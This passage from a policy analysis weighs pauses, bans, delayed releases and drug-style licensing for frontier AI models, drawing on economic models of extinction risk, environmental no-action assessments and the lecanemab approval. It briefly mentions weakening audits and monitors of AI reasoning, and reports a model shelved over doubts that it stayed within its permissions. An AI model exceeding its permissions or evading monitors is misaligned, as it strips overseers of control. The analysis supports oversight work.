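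In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now argues for a different kind of temporary limit, in which developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki thinks most surprising new abilities come from improvements in this kind of prediction. His main reason for a limit, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that he expects models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 to gain further transformative abilities, though he doesn't know which, and expects current methods of auditing models to become less effective.

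Supporters of prohibition think that no developer can safely build superintelligence at present, however long it tests its model. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a worldwide halt lasting decades. It argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

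In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that companies have admitted to losing control of their systems and that none has taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to halt. This overlooks OpenAI's pause on some of its Astra work the month before. Sanders had already proposed halting data centre construction in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

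The proposals differ most in what would end the halt.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time: at least six months |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A new law that expressly ends it |
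| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Advanced AI development | A working federal regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence | Nothing |
| Pachocki's limits, November 2026 | Training beyond an agreed level of perplexity | A concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning |

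A six-month delay has a clear end, but the safeguards may be no better by then. Pachocki's milestone fits ALARP most closely because it ties the end of the delay to a specific improvement, though someone independent would have to judge whether developers had reached it. The Act's pause would end when an institution was ready, whether or not models had become safer.

The permanent ban works more like the top line of HSE's triangle than like a reasonably practicable measure in the usual sense. Congress would declare a whole kind of system intolerable, and nobody would weigh the sacrifice against the risk in a particular case. It is unclear which systems the ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models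 arguably do that already, so the permanent ban could apply to models that many people would expect only the pause to cover.

Opponents of both kinds of halt stress what people would lose. Daniel Castro, president of the Washington think tank ITIF, calls banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and says more capable systems could speed up medical progress and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). This objection is stronger against a ban than against a delay, because a permanent ban may prevent a new medicine that a six-month delay would only postpone.

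Another argument against delay is that society needs better models to defend itself against other people's AI. In a September essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki called this the strongest case for continuing quickly, but warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A developer could meet part of this need by giving a model to network defenders while delaying its wider release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

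### Whether a delay would ever end

Many people worry that a delay will never end. Bostrom lists becoming a permanent ban among the ways a pause could backfire. He compares a society facing a launch date to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Each generation of leaders might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and eventually be replaced by another with the same preference.

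The risk that a pause lasts too long or becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that pauses alone has to resume development once its rivals catch up, or it will fall behind. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and that a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere else. The risk also depends on whether the pause ends by default. The data centre moratorium would continue if Congress did nothing, because a clause quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* keeps it in force until a later law "expressly terminates" it.

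Company pauses so far give little support to the fear that a delay will become permanent, since OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning. But the companies chose to pause and wanted to resume, so these cases are weak evidence of how a government would behave.

In the worked example, the developer could stop waiting after 18 months because each delay improved the safeguards less than the one before. But ALARP could make the delay permanent even if the safeguards stopped improving. The earlier figures assumed that waiting doesn't itself reduce the harm. Suppose instead that the model would become obsolete on a fixed date five years away, and that its benefits and harm were spread evenly over that time. Each six-month delay would then give up £3 billion of benefits and avoid £400 million of harm, even with the same safeguards. The ratio is 7.5, which is below D if D is 10, so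 the developer would have to keep delaying until the model was obsolete, after ten delays. A rule could prevent this by counting only the harm that better safeguards remove, and by requiring fresh evidence of progress for each extension.

### Whether safety research needs newer models

If researchers can study only older models during a halt, they may solve problems that the next generation won't have and miss new ones. This is a serious objection to not training a model, but a much weaker one to delaying release, because the developer's own researchers, and any outsiders it admits, can study the finished model in the meantime. For example, four outside groups studied GPT-2 before its full release.

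Even for training, the objection does not show that a pause should come later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month safety pause during a period of rapid AI progress. If everything researchers learn still applies to later systems, pausing at once is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. Pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of what researchers learn also goes out of date, the best pause starts after about nine months and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once. These figures come from one invented scenario, but they suggest that the quality of the research matters more than the exact timing of the pause. Delaying the pause by nine months also risks losing the opportunity to pause at all if progress is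 faster than expected.

### Whether progress would jump afterwards

During a halt, engineers may keep building chips and finding better training methods. When it ends, developers could use all of these at once, and AI might improve too fast for anyone to adapt. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A cap on training builds up unused methods, moving chips to safety work leaves computing power that a company could quickly move back, and delaying release leaves a capable model inside the company.

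Pachocki's proposal has this weakness, but it may leave less unused potential than a complete halt because developers could keep improving models after pretraining. Those improvements can be large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well at predicting text in pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

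In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed shared measures and published his company's figures, but said a complete scheme would have to make up for this one's drawbacks. Lorica reports that Anthropic's concerns include that companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The measure is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides words into more pieces than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per piece and makes its models look closer to any limit.

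Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think an overhang makes a delay harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Relaxing the cap gradually could prevent a jump, and they would also restrict research into better training methods while the cap is in place.

An ALARP assessment can include this risk by subtracting any later harm the delay causes from the harm it prevents. In the worked example, the six-month delay removes £2 billion of harm. If it also led to a jump that added £500 million of expected harm from later models, the net reduction would be £1.5 billion, and the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2. The developer would still have to delay unless the jump added more than £1.7 billion, which would push the ratio above 10.

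## Whether the net benefit of a general-purpose model can be assessed

The worked example has so far assumed figures for a model's benefits and expected harm, but a justification test would require someone to estimate both for a real model. This is manageable for a reactor, which makes one product that sells at a known price. A frontier model may write school essays, find flaws in bank software and suggest new drugs, and its developer can't list in advance everything customers will do with it.

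Benefit assessments therefore often list benefits without estimating their size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names four kinds of benefit from publishing a model's weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. It says these may outweigh the added risk but doesn't put a value on any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that Meta's framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments. It also warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and much of the harm can't be quantified.

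The assessment should also count only the benefit a new model would add, because people would go on using the models already on sale if a minister refused it. If the existing models bring £100 billion of benefits and the new one would raise this to £105 billion, refusing it would lose £5 billion of benefits, not the full £105 billion. Likewise, only the added harm should count, since an attacker could also use the older models.

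The added benefit may depend on who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a repair, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better model at once therefore doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off, but giving the model to the defender first does help. At least in cybersecurity, a minister would have to judge the release plan along with the model.

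Even an accurate estimate of net benefit would not show who gains and who loses. An engineered epidemic would harm people who never used the model, and so would warming caused by AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that, without stronger climate policy, this warming would offset between a fifth and a quarter of AI's economic gains.

### What AI is worth to its users

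Economists have measured AI's consumer surplus, the value that people get from it beyond what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they calculated an average value of $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

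A minority of enthusiasts account for much of the estimated benefit. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation caps valuations at $500, so the true average may be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, so people's answers may not match what they would do. The study also leaves out companies' profits and effects on other people, such as faster scientific discovery.

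The main problem with using the survey in a justification test is that it covered all AI tools together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that many people could switch easily. If one company had withheld one model, most of the $172 billion would probably have remained.

The change over time gives a rough idea of the added benefit. The average monthly valuation rose by $26.50 between the two surveys, which comes to about $31 billion a year for the 99 million people in the 2025 estimate. That rise combines the effects of all the models that every company released in those eight months, and some of it may simply reflect people learning to use AI better.

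Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, but it rose because the number of users grew. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, although Anthropic released Fable 5 during that period. Taken literally, this would mean that the newer models added nothing for the average user, but a survey of ordinary users could easily miss the value of a model that is mainly better at mathematics or security research.

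### From writing code to shipping software

Estimates of AI's benefit to programming depend heavily on what one counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used public activity and records of AI use from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

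The gains were smaller when measured by finished software. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. An official who counted commits would estimate a benefit six times as large as one who counted releases, and one who counted app use might find no benefit.

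Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two start out equally important and combine according to the standard formula with that elasticity:

output = [(A^−3 + E^−3) / 2]^(−1/3),

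where A is AI effort and E is human effort, both starting at 1. If human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only about 26%.

Early figures can also be too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that measured productivity often lags behind the adoption of a general-purpose technology. A minister who refused a model because it had not yet produced more finished software might have refused it too soon.

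### Growth against the risk of extinction

Other economists have tried to weigh AI as a whole against the worst it might do. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by a fraction g each year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

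δ × v < g.

Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. He sets g at 10%, five times the usual growth rate. If δ is 2%, δ times v is 12%, which is more than g, so society should never start. If δ is 1%, society should start, then stop once people are rich enough that v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. With γ at 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and the society in Jones's model runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit. Society then stops after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

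In a second version, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts the AI. It should go ahead if the chance of extinction is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is everyone's total wellbeing, with later years discounted. The table gives this break-even chance for an AI that raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, and for one that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. Jones also considers what happens if AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

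| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans is worth far more than infinite wealth, because the limit on what consumption can add doesn't apply to extra years of life. Assuming much longer lives is also why Bostrom found very high risks acceptable. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the break-even chance from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if they double.

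All these figures in effect use a D of 1. If D were 10, the 4.9% in the table would fall to about 0.5%, and the 29.0% to about 4%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares several scenarios for AI that could replace all human labour. It finds that a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop such AI if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. As in Jones's work, assuming that wellbeing has no upper limit can reverse the result.

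No single release would raise growth to 10%, but Jones's first rule can be scaled down. A model that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1% would justify at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of extinction (0.1% divided by 6). This limit doesn't depend on γ, because only the current value of v matters for a small gain. The choice of γ, which affects the results for AI as a whole more than any other assumption, is therefore much less important for one model, unless that model would also lengthen people's lives.

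Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, doesn't need an estimate of AI's benefits. He assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If s is the share of income to spend, his rule is

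s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year.

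Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. It also falls to zero in the main case if spending is made a fifth as effective. The case for delay was similarly sensitive to its assumptions. Jones's calculation is useful for deciding how much safety work to require, but it can't show whether AI is worth building.

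### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly each sector of the economy should adopt a technology such as AI. At first nobody knows whether it will cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology. With some letters changed, a sector should switch once

Y_new − Y_old > q × k × L.

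The left side is the extra output per year. On the right, q is the current yearly chance of a disaster, k is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the loss if it couldn't:

L = Y_old / (r − g_old) + (d − 1) × Y_new / (r − g_new).

Here r is the discount rate, the two g's are the technologies' growth rates, and d is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

In their example, the discount rate is 4% and output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. The new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Waiting helps to reveal the risk, because after 20 years without a disaster the chance that one will ever come falls to about 8%. The best policy is to introduce the technology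 in the least dangerous sectors first. Reaching the whole economy takes about 40 years if output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can spread more slowly because the damage from misuse grows as fast as the output. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. In the formula for L, 1 / (r − g_new) multiplies a year's net damage by about 71 at 2.6% growth and by 500 at 3.8%, so the result depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

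Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can reduce this problem by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is clearer. For a frontier model, that would mean approving some uses before others, much like restricted access. But they assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how widely it uses the technology. If people could learn only by using it, early trials would be more valuable. Adoption could also be faster if regulation prevented misuse.

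### How likely a catastrophe must be to cancel the benefit

These results give sceptics good reason to think that nobody can estimate a model's net benefit well enough to license it. Jones's break-even chances run from 1.9% to 95.1%, and no test of a model can establish which value of γ is right. The measured benefits are mostly those of AI in general, and they vary greatly depending on what one counts. An official who had already decided to approve a model could find respectable assumptions to justify it.

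Governments still have to make decisions with poor figures, as drug regulators do when they weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh accepts that unknown probabilities make expected values hard to use. But he thinks that giving up cost-benefit analysis would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

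Assessors can also make their judgements more systematically. Landolt and colleagues estimated attackers' and defenders' abilities using a panel of language models and a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. They then checked that releasing the model to defenders first remained the best choice across the range of estimates.

Another way to use poor figures is to start from the benefit and calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to cancel it. If B is the added benefit, K the number of deaths in the catastrophe and W the value of preventing one death, the break-even probability is

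p = B / (D × K × W).

Suppose a new model would bring $20 billion of added benefits in the year before competitors catch up. That is high compared with the $31 billion a year that American users gained from all the improvements between the two surveys, although the $20 billion could also include benefits to businesses. If each death is valued at $10 million, 2,000 expected deaths would offset the added benefits.

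| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even probability with D at 1 | Break-even probability with D at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 40 million |

These probabilities cover only attacks that would not have happened without the new model. Each would be four times as high at a value of $2.5 million per death, which is closer to the British figure used earlier.

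Suppose experts think that the model adds between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. With D at 1, the model passes at every probability in that range, and it would at least break even if the benefit were only $10 billion. A minister could approve it without knowing the risk or the benefit precisely. With D at 10, the break-even probability of 1 in 5,000 falls inside the range, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it can with a fixed limit. Better measurements of the benefit would probably not settle whether the model passes, because the estimates of risk differ by a factor of 100.

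The method is least helpful for extinction, because no expert can reliably tell a 1 in 4 million chance from one ten times as high. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If a single model accounted for a thousandth of a 5% risk, it would carry a 1 in 20,000 risk, and its added benefit would have to be $4 trillion instead of $20 billion to break even. A minister who believed the survey's estimates would have to refuse almost any model, however carefully economists had measured its benefits.

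## Comparing a project or product with doing without it

A minister may distrust any figure for a model's net benefit, including a break-even probability. Two established procedures compare having a project or product with doing without it, and neither requires officials to value every effect in money. In environmental assessment, officials must describe what would happen if nobody built the project, but they may approve it whatever the comparison shows. In medicine, the regulator compares how patients fared with and without a drug, and can refuse to let the company sell it.

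### What environmental law requires

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or approving a private railway. The statement describes the likely effects and compares the proposal with alternatives, including the no-action alternative of not carrying out the project.

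For decades this requirement came from regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, because the Act itself required only "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the Act in 2023, and the Council withdrew its regulations in 2025. The requirement now comes mainly from the Act, and each agency follows its own procedures.

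The Act, as published by govinfo, the US government's document service, requires an agency to describe the foreseeable environmental effects of going ahead with a proposal, including any unavoidable harm. For the no-action alternative, the agency must include "an analysis of any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" the proposal. But the same clause requires alternatives to "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". Doing nothing seldom does, so the clause, read literally, requires agencies to analyse an option that could hardly ever qualify as an alternative.

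What counts as no action depends on the decision. For an agency revising its plan for a forest, it means keeping the present plan, while for a company that wants to build something new, it means not building it. The consequences of no action include other people's responses. The Council's old guidance, reproduced in *What does the "no action" alternative include*, gives the example of a railway to an industrial site. If refusing the railway would lead someone to build a road and run more trucks, the agency should count the trucks as a consequence of no action. By the same reasoning, a developer deciding whether to withhold an AI model would have to consider customers who would use a rival's model instead.

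In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court limited which effects of a project federal agencies must study. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had overturned the federal approval, partly because the regulator had not properly studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025). A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), explains that courts must give agencies substantial deference, and that agencies need not assess separate projects that the proposed one might lead to.

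E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh calling the National Environmental Policy Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency can therefore find that a project would do serious environmental harm and still approve it, unless another law forbids it.

European law is similar. The EU's directive on environmental assessment requires a developer to describe the present state of the environment, called the baseline scenario, and how it would probably change without the project. The developer need only make a reasonable effort with the information available, but must also describe the alternatives it studied and explain its choice. Authorities must consider all this, but the EU's highest court held in the *Leth* case of 2013 that the directive doesn't prohibit projects that harm the environment.

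### How often agencies choose no action

US agencies sometimes choose no action, though there appears to be no official count of how often. In June 2024 the Bureau of Land Management chose it for the Ambler Road, a proposed 211-mile route to mining sites in northern Alaska, and so denied the road permission to cross federal land. In October 2025 President Trump overturned that refusal and ordered agencies to issue the permits. Most proposals never get the thorough comparison that a full impact statement provides. Officials have estimated that such statements make up fewer than 1% of reviews under NEPA.

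Court challenges seem to have stopped more projects than the comparison with not building them has. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenge under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It also complains that some lower courts turned a duty to study alternatives into a powerful weapon against infrastructure. If so, the Act has blocked projects mainly through litigation and delay, and we can learn little from that about whether the comparison changed officials' minds.

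Other critics call the no-action alternative a formality, because agencies can define a project's purpose so that only the project serves it. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, a 1991 appeal about expanding the airport in Toledo, Ohio, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had defined its purpose as helping to launch a cargo hub there. It studied only two options in depth, expansion and doing nothing, and given that purpose, it was bound to reject doing nothing. A divided court accepted this, though it warned agencies not to define their purposes so narrowly that only one option could meet them.

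An AI company could likewise rule out keeping its most capable model private by stating that its purpose is to release it. If its stated purpose is instead to help hospitals find cancers earlier, an existing model might be good enough, and withholding the new one becomes a real option.

### When a regulator can refuse a medicine

American drug law at first tested only for safety. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts how Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to reject the drug. After the thalidomide disaster, which mostly affected other countries, Congress in 1962 gave the FDA 180 days and required trials to show that a drug works.

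The statute, govinfo's *New drugs*, now forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. The copy of the FDA's rules on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, lists grounds for refusing approval that include too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, misleading labelling, and a lack of "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The official version, eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, also allows the applicant a hearing on whether such grounds exist.

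Under US and EU drug law, the company bears the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against it. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (OpenJurist), a US federal appeals court said that a drug's sponsor must show that the drug is both safe and effective. *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), which governs medicines authorized for the whole EU, requires authorities to refuse a drug if the applicant has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" its quality, safety or efficacy. *Refusal of a Marketing Authorisation*, a EUPATI training page for patients, lists the grounds for refusal in a companion directive, which include an unfavourable balance of benefits and risks.

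Drug regulators use their power to refuse a product. Sacks and colleagues (2014) studied 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first application and eventually approved 73.5%. In Europe, companies often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal, so the number of formal refusals understates how often drugs fail to win approval. British ministers, by contrast, have never refused to justify a reactor design.

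### Lecanemab in Europe

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes deposits of the protein amyloid beta from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. It slows the disease slightly but can also cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Doctors detect these side effects with scans and call them amyloid-related imaging abnormalities, or ARIA.

The European Medicines Agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) explains why the agency's committee recommended refusing the Alzheimer's drug that July. The company, Eisai, relied mainly on a trial in which 1,795 people received either the drug or a placebo. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. This 0.45-point difference was small, and the drug could cause swelling and bleeding in the brain,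 known as ARIA. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some patients had large bleeds that put them in hospital. The danger was greatest for people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that also makes Alzheimer's more likely.

Eisai asked the European Medicines Agency to reconsider and proposed excluding patients with two copies of the gene. The agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) gives the figures for the narrower group.

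| Result after 18 months | All patients | Patients with one copy of ApoE4 or none |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
| Brain swelling on the drug | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds on the drug | 16.9% | 12.9% |

In the narrower group, 1.3% of patients on placebo had swelling and 6.8% had bleeds, so the drug accounted for most of the swelling but only about half of the bleeds. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for this group.

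The 274 excluded patients made up 15% of the trial but accounted for much of the harm. If they made up the same share of the drug and placebo groups, about a third of those of them on the drug had swelling, and excluding them removed roughly 40% of the swelling cases among treated patients. The benefit to the remaining patients stayed about the same or rose slightly. The company's choice of a favourable subgroup after seeing the results was less suspect than such choices usually are, because the committee itself had pointed to the gene when it refused the drug.

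The approval requires doctors to scan patients' brains before treatment and before the fifth, seventh and fourteenth doses. A controlled access programme restricts the drug to the approved patients, and Eisai must run a safety study and an EU-wide register of people who take it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease*, patients on anticoagulants cannot receive the drug because anticoagulants could make bleeding worse. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, asked the committee to consider newer safety data. The committee upheld its opinion in February 2025, and the Commission authorized the drug that April.

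Regulators had to make a judgement about lecanemab even with good trial data. When the European agency initially refused the drug, the United States, Japan, China and South Korea had already approved it, according to *European Medicines Agency recommends refusal of marketing authorization of novel Alzheimer’s drug*, a notice from the German research centre DZNE. But regulators could observe what happens to people without the drug by looking at the placebo group. An environmental agency assessing a railway, or anyone assessing an AI model, has to predict what would happen without it.

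### A no-action comparison in a safety case

A developer could include such a prediction in a safety case without waiting for a new law. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company would predict what would happen over the next year if it kept the model private: which flaws defenders would probably miss, what attackers could do with the tools they already have, and when a rival would probably release something comparable. It would then do the same for a year with the model on sale and explain its choice. Anthropic already explains in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so this would be a modest addition.

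The EU's moving baseline suits AI better than one fixed at the present. If a rival's similar model is six months away, withholding a model would delay many of its benefits and harms by only six months. American practice is less suitable after Seven County, because a developer that borrowed that ruling's approach to separate projects could leave out of its assessment the more dangerous model that this one will help to build.

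The comparison can also mislead if every company assumes that the others will go ahead. Suppose three developers each have a model, any one of which would let attackers cause the same disaster. Each can say that withholding its own model would prevent nothing if another developer releases. If all three reason this way, all three release, although withholding all the models would have removed the danger. The Council's guidance refers to "predictable actions by others", so a regulator could ask developers for evidence that a rival plans to release. It could also require them to compare going ahead with the whole industry holding back.

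The developer would still be free to release the model, but the comparison would give outsiders a published reason they could check later. If it said that a rival was four months from a similar model and none had appeared a year later, the developer's next assessment would deserve less trust.

### Proposals for drug-style approval

Some people want a regulator that can refuse to approve an AI system. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that convincing the FDA about a drug takes work costing around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), another Chinese account, stresses that Hinton doesn't want to stop AI. The proposal is meant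 to make developers prove that a system is safe before release, instead of leaving the public to discover afterwards that it isn't.

Developers sometimes hold a model back without a regulator requiring it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had just shelved its newest model over doubts that it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. But OpenAI itself set the test and judged whether the model passed.

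Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's frontier AI with the trade in patent medicines. In 1916 government chemists tested a well-known "snake oil" and found it was mostly mineral oil, and its seller was fined $20. The comparison is loose, because the snake oil was ineffective, while people fear frontier models for what they can do.

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed scheme, with a procedure taken mainly from the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would first need a Training Authorization, covering security measures and forecasts of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate compliance with each one. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating how the developer may release it. According to the paper,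 nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements, and a company might break the rules by using an unapproved model internally.

This is closer to the 1938 US drug law than the 1962 one, because the regulator would check whether the model is safe but not whether it is worth having. Medicine regulators, by contrast, often approve dangerous products, such as toxic cancer drugs, because the benefit to patients outweighs the harm.

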